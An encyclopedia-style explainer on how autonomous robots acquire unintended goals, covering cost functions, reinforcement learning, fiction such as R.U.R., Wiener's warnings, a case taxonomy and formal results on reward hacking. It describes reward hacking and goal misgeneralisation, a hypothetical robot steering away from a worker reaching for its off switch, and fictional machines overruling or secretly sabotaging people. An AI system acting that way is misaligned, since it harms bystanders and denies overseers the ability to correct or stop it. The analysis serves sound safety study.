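# Unintended goals in deployed autonomous robots and the harm they can do

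## What autonomous robots are and how they are given goals

An autonomous robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and chooses its physical actions without step-by-step human direction. Self-driving taxis and warehouse vehicles that find their own way around a fallen box are autonomous, but a crane is not, because an operator controls every movement. People set an autonomous robot's goals in advance through rules, scores, examples and requests in words, and the robot works out the movements. A robot can hurt someone without any malfunction or revolt, because the goal it was given differs from the one people intended.

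A robot's *goal* is the outcome that its behaviour reliably brings about across varied situations. Its *specification* is whatever designers or users write down or say to tell it what to do. Because the goal is defined by what the robot actually does, it can differ from the specification. The robot's *policy* is the rule that turns what it senses into actions. Today the policy is often a neural network, a large mathematical function whose numerical settings a computer adjusts during training.

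### Robots in service in 2026

The number of robots working in factories worldwide reached 5 million in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier. This count comes from *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association and the standard source for the figure. Factories installed over 600,000 new robots in 2025, 59% of them in China, and IFR forecasts 655,000 installations for 2026.

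The number of autonomous factory robots is below five million, because IFR's count also covers robots that aren't autonomous. IFR uses an international standard, given in its *Focusing on High-End Precision Manufacturing to Explore New Pathways* (2026), that defines an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator". An arm that repeats one weld all day with no camera can meet that definition. In *Pure Vision-Language-Action (VLA) Models*, a survey of robot learning, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) note that robots have historically run on pre-programmed instructions, especially in simple repetitive work such as assembly lines. The number of autonomous robots is probably rising, though. The Robot Report's *IFR names top 5 global robotics trends of 2026* (2026) lists greater autonomy through AI first.

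Figures for robots outside factories count sales, not robots in use. Suppliers sold almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, up 24%, according to IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Of these, 117,500 were for transport and logistics, which includes warehouse vehicles and delivery robots. Households bought about 34.2 million consumer robots, mostly for domestic chores. IFR draws these figures from a sample of 238 suppliers and does not scale them up to the whole industry.

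Robotaxis are few by comparison, but they move fast among people who never agreed to share the road with them. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (Dimauro, 2026) reports that Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, had 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. The plan comes from unnamed sources, and Waymo had not responded when Reuters relayed it in *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports* (Ramirez). *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites regulator data showing that Waymo's cars completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, about 51,000 a day. They drove nearly half of their miles without a passenger.

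The technology company Baidu owns Apollo Go, China's largest robotaxi service. Morgan Stanley forecasts that China's robotaxi fleet could reach a million vehicles by 2035 (The Straits Times, *China’s Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*, 2026). Whole cities would depend on robotaxis if fleets grew that large.

Drones range from aircraft that fly through a list of map points to ones that find their own path around obstacles. Humanoids are the newest type and still rare. IFR counts about 7,000 full-size ones sold in 2025, and says that most current uses are specialised and often need a person to steer the machine remotely. A humanoid is not autonomous while someone is steering it. According to *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Таралеж, some buyers wanted humanoids mainly to gather training data, and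 carmakers that test them usually run fewer than ten.

### Five ways a goal gets into a robot

The oldest way to give a robot a goal is to write rules for its behaviour. A programmer might specify that the robot waits if the signal is red, and that its motors stop if something is within half a metre of the front bumper. These rules include *fallback behaviours*, such as stopping, pulling over or calling a person, for when the robot is unsure or something has gone wrong. Fallbacks contain goals too. An instruction to halt whenever the camera image is unclear gives standing still priority over every other outcome at that moment, which is sensible on a pavement but less obviously so on a level crossing, where a train could hit the robot.

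Rules become unwieldy when the robot has thousands of possible movements to choose from. Engineers then use a planner. The planner generates many candidate paths, predicts where each leads, gives each a number and sends the path with the lowest number to the motors. The formula that produces the number is the *cost function*, and the goal sits in its terms and in their weights. Take an invented delivery robot with the cost

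cost = travel time in seconds + w × shortfall in clearance

where the shortfall is the number of metres by which the robot comes closer than one metre to a person. Suppose that it can squeeze past a pedestrian at half a metre and take 20 seconds, or swing wide at a full metre and take 24. The close path costs 20 + 0.5w and the wide one costs 24. If w is below 8, the robot squeezes past; if w is above 8, it swings wide. Nobody wrote a line about courtesy. The choice of w settled how many seconds of delay a metre of lost clearance is worth.

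Clearance in this formula is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the designers care about, which is whether people are safe and at ease. No sensor can measure that directly, so they measure distance in metres. Designers can also forbid outcomes outright instead of penalizing them. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) formally defines physical safety as avoiding an unsafe subset of the physical states of the robot and its environment. A planner can discard every path that passes through those states before it scores the rest.

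With *reinforcement learning* the developers write no behaviour and no plan. They write a reward, a formula that scores each moment of practice, and an algorithm searches for a policy that collects as much of it as possible. For a robot that has to climb kerbs, the reward might add one point for every ten centimetres of progress and subtract a hundred for tipping over. At first the policy produces more or less random movements in a simulator. After each batch of attempts the algorithm adjusts the network, so that movements which led to high scores become more likely and movements which led to low scores become less likely. After a great many attempts the simulated robot climbs kerbs. In the usual formulation the algorithm seeks the policy with the highest expected value of

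r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ, a number slightly below 1, makes early reward count for a little more than late reward.

The reward normally stays behind in the training software. The robot on the street carries the policy, a network that earned high scores in practice, and usually nothing aboard checks whether its movements would still earn them. (A robot that goes on learning in service is an exception.)

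Simulators make this much practice feasible, both for reinforcement learning and for other methods. Baidu claims that Apollo World, a system it already uses to train Apollo Go's cars, can generate up to 100,000 kilometres of driving a day, about as much as one real car with a safety driver covers in three years of testing.

*Imitation learning* replaces the score with examples. People drive the car or guide the robot's arm while a computer records what the sensors registered and what the person did. The training program then adjusts the network until its actions match the person's. A common version minimises

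−Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to the person's action aₜ in the situation sₜ. The sum is large wherever the network finds the human action unlikely, so training pulls the network towards that action. Tesla trains its driving network on video of human driving, The Straits Times reports. The formula measures resemblance and has no term for where the driver was heading or why. There is hardly any specification here in the ordinary sense, and whatever goal the robot ends up with comes from regularities in the recordings.

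A robot trained to copy one task can do only that task. A *vision-language-action model* also takes an instruction as input, so a single network can fold a towel or pick up a cup, depending on the instruction. Zhang and colleagues describe the typical design in their survey. The model converts the camera images and the instruction into tokens, the small coded units in which language models process text, and adds tokens for the robot's own state, such as its joint angles. It then generates action tokens one after another, much as a chatbot generates words, and the robot's software converts these into movement. The process repeats with new sensor readings. Other designs, which the survey groups as diffusion-based, start from random noise and refine it into a motion.

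Vision-language-action models learn from large numbers of recorded demonstrations. RT-1, an early model from 2022, learned from 130,000 demonstrations, and the Open X-Embodiment collection combines robot data from 21 institutions and covers 527 skills. A model's goal comes from both the demonstrations, which establish what "put the cup away" usually looks like, and the user's spoken instruction. Developers also combine methods, and the survey has separate classes for models that use reinforcement learning and for hybrids.

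The fifth way is to have a language model turn the request into a step-by-step plan and a separate controller carry out each step. UAV-VLA, one system in the survey, generates drone missions from satellite images this way. People can read the plan to check it, but Sinha and colleagues treat the plan and the executed movement as separate places where a robot can depart from what people want. In their example, "pick up the bag" is a good step for a bag of crisps, but it doesn't specify how hard the gripper should squeeze, which another component sets according to its own goal.

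### One delivery from order to doorstep

Real robots combine these methods. A hypothetical pavement robot has six wheels, a small arm and all five methods, which is more than most real ones would have. A pharmacist loads a parcel and says, "Take this to 14 Mill Lane and leave it somewhere dry."

A language model turns the sentence into steps: drive to the gate, go through it, find a covered spot near the door, put the parcel down, and come back. The user's specification enters here, and the model has already filled a gap in it by interpreting "somewhere dry" as "under cover". A route planner then searches the map for the route to Mill Lane with the lowest score, which is the travel time in minutes plus a penalty for each road crossing. The size of that penalty reflects the designers' view of how much a crossing matters.

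As the robot moves, its cameras and laser scanner update its picture of the surroundings many times a second, and a perception network labels what is in it: a kerb, a bicycle, two adults and a pushchair. This stage is nearly free of goals, but the designers chose the list of categories, and the robot can give a pushchair extra room only if "pushchair" is on the list. The software uses these labels and each object's speed to predict where everything will be in the next few seconds. The local planner then compares paths round the pushchair, and the weight w determines whether it takes the tight one or the wide one.

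The pedestrian signal at the corner is red. The path the planner scores best leads straight across, but a hand-written rule blocks it, so the robot waits. At the kerb on the far side, the planner hands control to a policy trained by reinforcement learning, which turns wheel speeds and body tilt directly into motor commands. The policy's goal is whatever it learned in training.

The gate on Mill Lane has a latch. A vision-language-action model takes the camera image and the step "go through the gate", and moves the robot's arm the way people moved it in its training recordings. If the latch does not open after three attempts, a fallback stops the robot, keeps the parcel locked in and calls a remote operator. If the latch opens, the robot rolls to the porch, and the same model sets the parcel down.

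At the lowest level, motor controllers compare the wheels' actual speed with the speed set by the software, and correct the electric current hundreds of times a second. They work the same way whether the robot's plan is good or bad.

### A goal without feelings

No single component of this robot contains the goal of delivering the parcel. Its behavior comes from a sentence, two cost functions, a rule about signals, some trained networks and a fallback, made by several people in different years. Yet anyone who watches the robot for a week can tell that it gets parcels to doors. If one street is closed, it takes another. The parcel still arrives when the bins are moved, the weather changes or the robot is sent to a different house. The word "goal" refers to this regularity, which a person can establish without examining the robot's internals, by blocking some of its routes and recording what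 it does.

A robot with a goal adjusts what it does when something is in the way. A delivery robot will go uphill, reverse, or wait four minutes at a signal if that gets the parcel there. A river reliably runs downhill, but it doesn't have a goal in this sense, because when it is dammed, the water collects behind the dam even if a short detour uphill would let it through. Having a goal is a matter of degree, and a thermostat has one in a very weak sense while a robotaxi has one in a stronger sense. The test doesn't refer to feelings, wishes or awareness. Whether any machine has those is a separate question, and robots could have goals in this sense, and do damage in pursuit of them, whatever the answer.

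The test must cover varied situations. Two delivery robots may behave identically for a year even if one has the goal of reaching the address on the label and the other has the goal of reaching the nearest green door. The difference will not show until someone repaints a door, and developers can test only a limited number of such changes. The difference between the situations a robot met in training and those it meets in use is called *distribution shift*, and some of it is unavoidable. Zhang and colleagues observe that robot data is costly to collect and that rare cases are often under-represented in it. A robot trained on dry pavements in one city will eventually encounter snow, a street market or a child in costume.

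## How rebellion differs from malfunction and from unintended harm

Karel Čapek's 1920 Czech play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* introduced the word "robot" and also depicted a robot revolt. In the play, a factory sells artificial workers made of synthetic flesh to every country. The workers organise, issue a manifesto that declares man an outlaw, and kill everyone except one builder. Before the fighting reaches the factory, a robot called Radius says: "I don't want a master. I want to be master over others." Radius knows who commands him and refuses to obey because he wants to command. This is *rebellion* in the strict sense, meaning deliberate action against an authority that the robot recognises, taken because its own aims conflict with that authority.

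Yet robots in the play kill many people before any of them revolts. A newspaper in the second act reports that robot soldiers have killed more than 700,000 citizens of an occupied territory, and Helena, the general manager's wife, concludes that their commander ordered it. Robot infantry in Madrid fire on a crowd and kill or wound nine thousand. Meanwhile, no more children are being born. Dr. Gall, a scientist at the factory, thinks robots have made people superfluous, a result nobody ordered or wanted.

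The revolt starts with Helena, who persuaded Gall to make a few hundred robots more like people, hoping they would understand people better and not hate them. Gall adjusted what he calls their "irritability", and Radius is one result. When Radius smashes some statues, the staff treat it as an "attack", a known fault, and a standing order sends every robot that has one to the stamping mill. Gall examines Radius but cannot decide whether he is showing stubbornness, anger or revolt. Helena has Radius spared. Nobody at the factory meant to make a robot that would rebel, and people at first mistook Radius's rebellion for a malfunction.

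In two American stories from the mid-twentieth century, people lose control of their machines without a revolt. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), small black humanoids arrive in a town with a Prime Directive "to serve and obey and guard men from harm". They offer their work free, replace the police officers and bank tellers, and forbid anything that might hurt anyone. People who resist get brain surgery that leaves them content. Their inventor, Sledge, designed them so that people could not exploit them. He tries to stop them with a beam aimed at their home planet, but fails and is operated on himself.

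In Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four great computers called Machines run the world's economy, and small errors appear in their work. The politician in charge suspects that members of an anti-Machine society are disobeying the Machines' instructions. Susan Calvin, an expert on robots, works out that the errors are deliberate. Asimov's robots follow a First Law, which forbids them to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction, and the Machines have extended it to cover humanity as a whole. Humanity needs the Machines, so they secretly do a little damage to the people who want to get rid of them. In both stories the machines take control by pursuing the purpose people gave them.

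### The artificial slave and the wrong purpose

These plots are much older than electronics. LaGrandeur (2013), in *Artificial Slaves, and Their Relevance Today*, follows the artificial servant from Aristotle to Shakespeare. Aristotle imagined instruments that do their own work, either on command or by anticipating what people need (in a passage quoted by a Stanford Humanities Center essay). In a Renaissance play by Robert Greene, Friar Bacon tries to make a talking bronze head that will build a wall around all of England. LaGrandeur finds one paradox in all these tales: the servant extends its master's powers, but the master fears that it will displace him. Master and slave might change places because the servants are hard to control.

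LaGrandeur's pattern helps explain why people call it "rebellion" when a machine does something unwelcome, since a slave who stops serving has rebelled. But machines can displace people without revolting, as Williamson's humanoids displace everyone by serving them. Aristotle's two kinds of instrument can also go wrong while they serve, either by waiting for a command and getting a bad one or by anticipating what is wanted and guessing wrong.

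*The Persistent Peril of the Artificial Slave* (LaGrandeur, 2012) quotes the scholar Timothy Lenoir, who holds that the founders of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines, hoped to secure "mastery and control". One of those founders, Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought this control was shakier than the public believed. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) argues against the common view that machines can produce only what people have put into them, and that people can therefore always step in and change a machine's course. Wiener's counterexample was a draughts program that studied the record of past games and changed the weight it gave to features of the board. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

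Wiener then made two arguments. One compares machines with slaves. An owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but Wiener held that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. A clever Greek slave, he reasoned, must often have managed his Roman master. The other argument does not assume that the machine resembles a slave or has a will. Wiener recalled stories in which magic grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as consolation money after factory machinery kills his son. Wiener's industrial example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which bankrupts its owner by making bottles that nobody will buy. He also feared that a machine trained on a war game might sacrifice the nation to win on points. He warned that people who communicate only part of their purpose to a machine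 should expect poor results, and that they had better be sure its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

Wiener gave this advice for machines that act too fast for people to stop them in time and whose results are irrevocable. A stop button helps only if the operator knows that something is wrong. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand because he cannot sense his body's position.

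Wiener's evidence for the warning about purposes was mostly stories and invented examples. The draughts program outplayed its programmer, but it still played to win, as the programmer wanted. Wiener showed how a machine could do harm without breaking down or disobeying, but not how often that happens.

### Four questions that sort a case

Anyone who investigates a robot that did harm can ask:

1. Did every part work as built?
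2. Did the robot competently pursue some outcome?
3. Did the designers intend that outcome?
4. Did the robot act against an authority it recognised, because their aims conflicted?

If a part failed, the case is at least partly a malfunction. If every part worked and the robot competently brought about something its designers did not intend, the harm came from an unintended goal. It was a rebellion only if the robot also defied an authority it recognised, because their aims conflicted.

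Competence is the least obvious of these, and an investigator can test for it in the same way as for a goal, by blocking the robot's path. A bollard stops a delivery robot that veers left because of a seized wheel, but a robot that has learned to seek out green doors goes round it. Harm from an unintended goal can therefore continue after a fix that would have ended harm from a fault. If someone fences off one route to the wrong door, the robot may find another.

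The table applies the questions to seven things that could happen with a delivery robot.

| Case | Parts worked as built? | Competently pursued an outcome? | Designers intended it? | Defied a recognised authority over conflicting aims? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor fault: a wheel seizes and the robot swerves into the road | No | No | Does not arise | No |
| Perception error: the software labels a crouching child as a bin bag | Arguable | Yes, delivery | Yes | No |
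| Specification failure: the penalty for passing close to people is too small | Yes | Yes, speed at pedestrians' expense | No | No |
| Goal misgeneralisation: the robot was trained to reach the right address but learned to reach green doors | Yes | Yes, reaching green doors | No | No |
| Resistance to being stopped: the robot steers away from a worker who reaches for its switch | Yes | Yes, staying in motion | No | Not necessarily |
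| Hijacking: an intruder sends the robot to a different address | Arguable | Yes, the intruder's errand | No | No |
| True revolt: the robot understands its operator's order and refuses because it has other aims | Yes | Yes, its own aims | No | Yes |

*Specification failure* and *goal misgeneralisation* get the same four answers. In specification failure, the specification omits or misstates part of what people meant. In goal misgeneralisation, a robot trained on a correct objective competently pursues a different goal in new situations. To tell them apart, investigators can also ask whether a robot that followed the specification faithfully would have done the same harm. If so, the specification is wrong and someone has to rewrite it. If not, the specification was right but the robot learned something else, so rewriting it won't help.

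A hijacked robot correctly follows orders from the wrong person. The robot that mistakes a child for a bin bag has the right goal but misperceives what is in the street. Čapek's robot soldiers fit none of the seven rows, because their parts worked, they were competent, and their commander intended the killing.

To recognise an authority, a robot has to treat some people's orders differently from other people's, for instance by changing course for its operator but not for a passer-by. It also has to register a given order as one of the operator's. A robot that misses a stop command because of radio noise has therefore not defied anyone. The robot that steers away from the worker's hand may not have either. Staying switched on can be an instrumental goal, which a robot pursues only because it helps to achieve another goal, and the robot may be treating the worker as just another obstacle on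 the way to the door.

Williamson's humanoids are harder to classify. Their directive requires them to obey, yet they overrule Sledge, who gave it to them. They do so to guard people from harm, which the same directive demands, and they have no conflicting aim of their own. Sledge's mistake looks like a specification failure, because he gave the humanoids two duties that can conflict and didn't specify in the directive's wording which takes priority.

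### What "not designed to rebel" guarantees

A manufacturer may truthfully say, "We did not design this robot to rebel." This is a statement about the manufacturer, and it means that nobody wrote a rule for defying people or rewarded defiance in training. An investigator can then stop looking for a hostile designer. If the robot runs entirely on hand-written rules, the investigator can also check the rules for anything that amounts to defiance.

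The statement "We didn't design it to do that" guarantees much less about a robot with a learned policy, because a training algorithm rather than a person determined its movements. The statement is true of much of what the robot does, including useful behaviour such as the way it shifts its weight as it climbs a kerb.

Harm from unintended goals is by definition not designed, so the manufacturer's statement cannot rule it out. Nor does it rule out motor faults, hijackers, owners who give harmful orders or, strictly speaking, even rebellion, which can also be undesigned. In R.U.R., Gall and Helena altered the robots so that they would get on better with people, but Radius, one of the altered robots, rebelled.

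"We designed this robot to obey" is a stronger claim, and obedience does protect people against some harms. An obedient robot stops when its operator tells it to, which helps if the operator notices the problem in time. But an obedient robot can still do harm. The robot soldiers in *R.U.R.* killed because they were ordered to, and a real obedient robot would do the same if its owner ordered it to kill someone. Wiener's bottle factory ruins its owner by doing exactly what its program requires. Some people argue that machines lack any drive to dominate. Even if they are right, that rules out at most the cases in the bottom row of the table.

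### Whether a robot can have a goal at all

A critic might object to this way of sorting cases by arguing that machines have no goals. On this view, a robot is current running through circuits, and the only goals are those of the people who built it and use it, so it makes no sense to ask whether the robot pursued the wrong one.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested getting round this by asking what kind of description best predicts a thing's behaviour. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) use two of his "stances" in *Agents and Devices*. An observer taking the *physical stance* predicts what a thing will do from the laws of physics and what it is made of. An observer taking the *intentional stance* treats it as a rational agent whose beliefs and desires govern its actions. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't help, because the observer would still have to explain why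 it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case because the rule "heat if it is too cold" and the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

Their third example is AlphaGo, a program that played the board game Go. Part of it was a neural network that could play at a high level by reacting to the board, without searching through future moves. A mechanical description of that network is mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while the description "it wants to win at Go" fits on one line. A robot's policy is often a network of the same general kind, so the fact that a robot only reacts to its inputs does not prove that it lacks a goal.

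A critic may reply that anyone can describe anything as having a goal if they try hard enough. Orseau and colleagues turned the choice of description into a calculation, and in that calculation some things come out without goals. They compare two explanations of a behaviour. A *device* responds to each input according to a fixed table, with occasional slips. An *agent* has a goal and usually takes one of the best available actions towards it. If an observer starts out thinking the two equally likely, then by Bayes' rule

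P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

where G is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over the possible goals, and D is its probability averaged over the possible devices.

They tried this on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible goals were the balloons. The possible devices responded only to their last move and to what was in the next square, which still allows about 10¹⁴ devices. The calculation classified a triangle that ran in circles for 25 steps as a device, with near certainty. It classified one that went straight to the magenta balloon as an agent, at odds of roughly 940 to 1. Another triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, and it was still clearly an agent, so a robot can have a goal even if it pursues it clumsily. A triangle that followed the walls looked as if it wanted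 to avoid them, but the calculation favoured a device with the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right".

This is a toy world, and the answer depends on which goals the observer considers. In one run the triangle headed for one balloon and then switched to another. The calculation strongly favoured an agent if it allowed for a change of goal, and favoured a device if it didn't. Similarly, engineers who never considered a robot's unintended goal could mistake the robot for a mere mechanism. Along part of a corridor, the calculation nearly ruled out one balloon but did not yet show which of the others the triangle was heading for. In the same way, an engineer who has watched a delivery robot only on streets where every customer has a green door cannot yet tell whether its goal is to reach customers or green doors.

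*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects, and derives from this definition an algorithm for finding agents in data. Suppose that a customer's right-hand gate leads to the porch and the left-hand one to a yard, and that builders then swap where the gates lead. A robot with the goal of reaching the porch would switch to the left-hand gate, while a wind-up toy would keep going through the right-hand gate and end up in the yard.

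The definition is harder to apply to a robot whose learning stopped when it left the factory. Its policy may be to take the right-hand gate for ever, but if the gates had been the other way round in the simulator, training would have produced a policy that goes left. On this reading the adapting happens during training, so the agent is arguably the robot together with its training process. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) handles a related problem by building on a version of the definition in which systems would adapt if they were aware of the change, so a robot with no information about the gates can still qualify. The paper calls this *functional agency* because it concerns how a system behaves, not what it experiences. It concedes that AI researchers use looser conditions for agency than people apply to human beings.

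The objection therefore fails against unintended harm. Anyone who dislikes the word "goal" can say "the outcome that the behaviour reliably brings about" and give the same answers for specification failure and goal misgeneralisation. The objection has more force against talk of rebellion, because a robot that rebels must have its own aims and recognise an authority, and a pattern in its movements may show neither. The critic is also right to worry about blame. Saying that a robot had the goal of reaching green doors doesn't excuse the company that trained it where every customer's door was green.

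### Where the categories blur

Perception errors are hard to classify as either malfunction or unintended harm, because "as built" has two meanings for a neural network. A network that labels a child as a bin bag has run its calculations correctly but failed at its job of recognising children. Investigators can settle some of these cases by checking what the manufacturer promised. If the requirement was to detect 999 children in 1,000 and the network detects 950, it has a defect. If the network meets the requirement and this child was the one in a thousand it missed, the fault may lie in the specification, with whoever accepted that number.

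An apparent error can also result from the designers' choices. If they left pushchairs off a robot's list of categories, an engineer who reads the log will see a wrong label, but the incomplete list caused it.

Many accidents will have several causes. Suppose a robot's sensor fails on a level crossing and its fallback instruction to halt leaves it standing on the tracks. The sensor malfunctioned, but the fallback worked as written. Asking the questions about each cause is more useful than asking them about the accident as a whole, because improving only the sensor would leave the bad rule in place, and the next fault of any kind could trigger it again.

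A robot's designers seldom all intend the same thing. A company's managers may want fast deliveries while its safety engineers want wide clearances, and the weight in the cost function may be a compromise that nobody fully supports. When that robot squeezes past a pedestrian, it does what some of its designers intended and others did not. Hijacking can also be hard to classify. An intruder who breaks into the control system is clearly a hijacker, but it is less clear whether a passer-by is one if he simply tells a talking robot to leave the parcel with him.

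The hardest distinction to draw is between resistance and revolt. If a language model makes the robot's plans, the robot may be able to state who its operator is and what the operator has just ordered. Suppose this robot keeps delivering after a clear order to stop. An investigator who varied the orders might find that it disobeys the operator only when obeying would end the delivery. A conflict of aims would then explain the refusal, as it does with Radius. It could still be unclear whether the robot recognises the operator as an authority or has only learned that doing what the operator says usually gets parcels delivered.

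## Robots that do what was written instead of what was meant

The omission or misstatement behind a specification failure may be in a reward or in a cost function. (Instructions in words have gaps too, but those arise differently.)

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sorts these mistakes into three types, any of which could affect a delivery robot. Its designers may measure the right things but weigh them badly, for example by making the penalty for passing close to people too small. They may measure the wrong thing, such as average speed when they want short delivery times, so that the robot takes a detour round the park because it can drive faster there. Or they may measure the right thing in too few places. If the cost function counts near misses only on main roads, the planner will route the robot close to people on side streets.

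Engineers can correct a cost function with a software update, and the planner applies the new weight to the next path. Correcting a reward takes longer because they have to train a new policy.

### The humanoid that kicked a man in the nose

In February 2026 a video circulated of a G1, a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Unitree, losing its balance while performing for a crowd in China. The news site Futurism reports that the robot thrashed its limbs as it hit the ground and struck a man in the nose. He appeared to be its operator and had tried to grab it to stop it tipping over. Later in the video he squats with his nose bleeding. A G1 weighs about 32 kilograms, and its joints produce more than 100 newton metres of torque, according to the Greek newspaper Ta Nea.

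Eren Chen, who shared the footage and says he works for another robotics firm, Booster Robotics, wrote that Unitree's robot "is trained to do whatever it takes to stand up after a fall" and that it kicked the man while trying to get up. His explanation spread with the video, but Unitree has not confirmed this or any other cause in the published reports. Futurism's article includes no statement from the company, and Chen's was still the only explanation when Ta Nea retold the story in June.

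Chen's account is plausible, because developers do use reinforcement learning to train humanoids to get up. *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots* explains that controllers for this are difficult to design by hand, since a humanoid can land in so many positions and on so many kinds of ground. *Learning Humanoid Standing-up Control across Diverse Postures* presents HoST, a system that learned the skill from scratch in simulation. Its developers then ran it on a real G1. heise's *HoST makes every humanoid robot stand up* reports that the robot got up from almost every position, even when it was knocked. A policy like that might well respond to an operator's hands as it does to a knock, by continuing to get up. But HoST is a research controller, and nothing published connects it with the robot on the stage.

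The footage also fits other explanations. Futurism notes that in other videos G1s often, but not always, thrash in random directions when they fall. If the thrashing does not help the robot get up, the robot was not competently pursuing a goal, and the case looks more like a fault or a controller in a position that never came up in training. Unitree could settle the matter by publishing the reward function and the robot's log.

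### Eighteen points for a violent recovery

An invented example shows how a reward could produce the behaviour Chen describes. Each practice attempt lasts 20 seconds from the moment the robot falls, and the robot earns one point for every second it is upright. A gentle recovery with slow limb movements takes 6 seconds and earns 14 points. A violent recovery takes 2 seconds and earns 18 points, but it has a 5% chance of striking someone when people are nearby. The reward includes no penalty for striking people, so training favours the violent recovery.

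Let C be what a strike costs, in the same points, according to the people who commissioned the robot. The true values are then

gentle: 14

violent: 18 − 0.05C

If C is 200, the violent recovery is worth 8 points once the harm is counted, well below the gentle one. The two are equal at C = 80, and above that the gentle recovery is better. One point is one second of standing, so designers who are content with this reward are in effect treating a broken nose as less bad than the loss of 80 seconds of standing, which hardly any of them would agree to if asked.

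The 5% chance of a strike matters as much as the penalty of 200. With that penalty, the violent recovery is worse only if the chance of a strike is above 2%. In a fenced-off laboratory the chance is zero and the violent recovery is better, so the engineers who wrote the reward may never see anything wrong with it.

The obvious repair, subtracting 200 points whenever the robot hits a person, changes nothing if the simulator contains only a robot and a floor. No recovery ever touches anyone there, so the new term is zero in every attempt. The gentle recovery still scores 14 and the violent one 18. The algorithm learns only from the scores, so it adjusts the network exactly as it did before, and the robot kicks as hard as ever. Because the reward is now correct as written, the fault has, strictly speaking, moved from the specification to the training, which makes this problem related to goal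 misgeneralisation.

Putting a few people into the simulator may not be enough either. Say that someone stands nearby in a fraction q of the simulated falls, and that the policy has no means of sensing people, so that it must use the same recovery everywhere. The violent recovery then scores

18 − (0.05 × 200 × q) = 18 − 10q

which stays above 14 until q reaches 0.4. With people present in one fall out of ten, the penalty would have to exceed 800 points before training favoured the gentle recovery. A policy that could sense people might learn to be gentle only around them, which would be ideal, but it too has to meet them in training first.

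### How rarely a proxy is safe

How often does a proxy leave room for this kind of reversal? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal answer. They call a proxy *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

proxy(π′) > proxy(π) and true(π′) < true(π)

where proxy(π) is the total reward that policy π can expect under the proxy, and true(π) is the total it can expect under the reward that people really care about. In other words, some change of policy raises the score and makes things worse. The two recoveries fit the definition whenever a strike costs more than 80.

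"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic (proxy 1, true 1) above cleaning the other two rooms (proxy 0, true 2). A proxy that rewards both the attic and the bedroom never ranks a worse outcome above a better one. Roughly, designers can leave things out as long as everything they omit, taken together, matters less than any single thing they include.

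The rule holds for a robot that either cleans a room or doesn't, but it fails if the robot can also clean a room on only some days. On the proxy that omits the kitchen, cleaning the attic daily and the bedroom one day in ten scores 1.1, which is also its true value. Cleaning the attic and the kitchen daily scores 1 on the proxy, but its true value is 2. The proxy is therefore hackable, because the worse policy scores higher on it.

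Skalse and colleagues proved that, in general, some change of policy raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. Across all policies, including those that act partly at random, the only exceptions are when the proxy ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks no policy above another. The proof covers any environment with a finite number of situations and actions. A policy's total reward is a sum over situations and actions of how often the policy takes each action there, multiplied by the reward for it. If those frequencies are treated as coordinates, every policy is a point in a space, and each reward increases in one direction across that space. If the proxy and the true reward increase in different directions, some step raises one and lowers the other. Policies that act at random fill the gaps between the points,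 so such a step is always available.

The problem remains even when only policies with near-maximum proxy scores are considered, but limiting the robot to a finite list of policies helps. For any true reward and any finite list in which at least two policies behave differently, there is a proxy that is not constant, does not exactly copy the true ranking, and never scores a policy above one that is better under the true reward. This applies to a humanoid that picks from five approved ways of getting up, although the theorem shows only that such a proxy exists, and the designers may not find it.

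Hackability is, in the paper's words, "far from a guarantee of hacking", because training may never reach the bad policy. The definition also covers pairs of proxy and true rewards that are harmless in practice. For example, a dishwashing robot that solved climate change would score badly on the dishwashing reward but very well on the true one. No robot will learn to solve climate change while training to wash dishes, so this mismatch does no harm.

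*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the strict standard too restrictive and argues that a good definition needs a threshold for the true reward, below which hacking has occurred. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states the resulting definition formally. It considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, and it calls such a proxy hackable if the policy that scores best on it earns less true reward than the reference policy.

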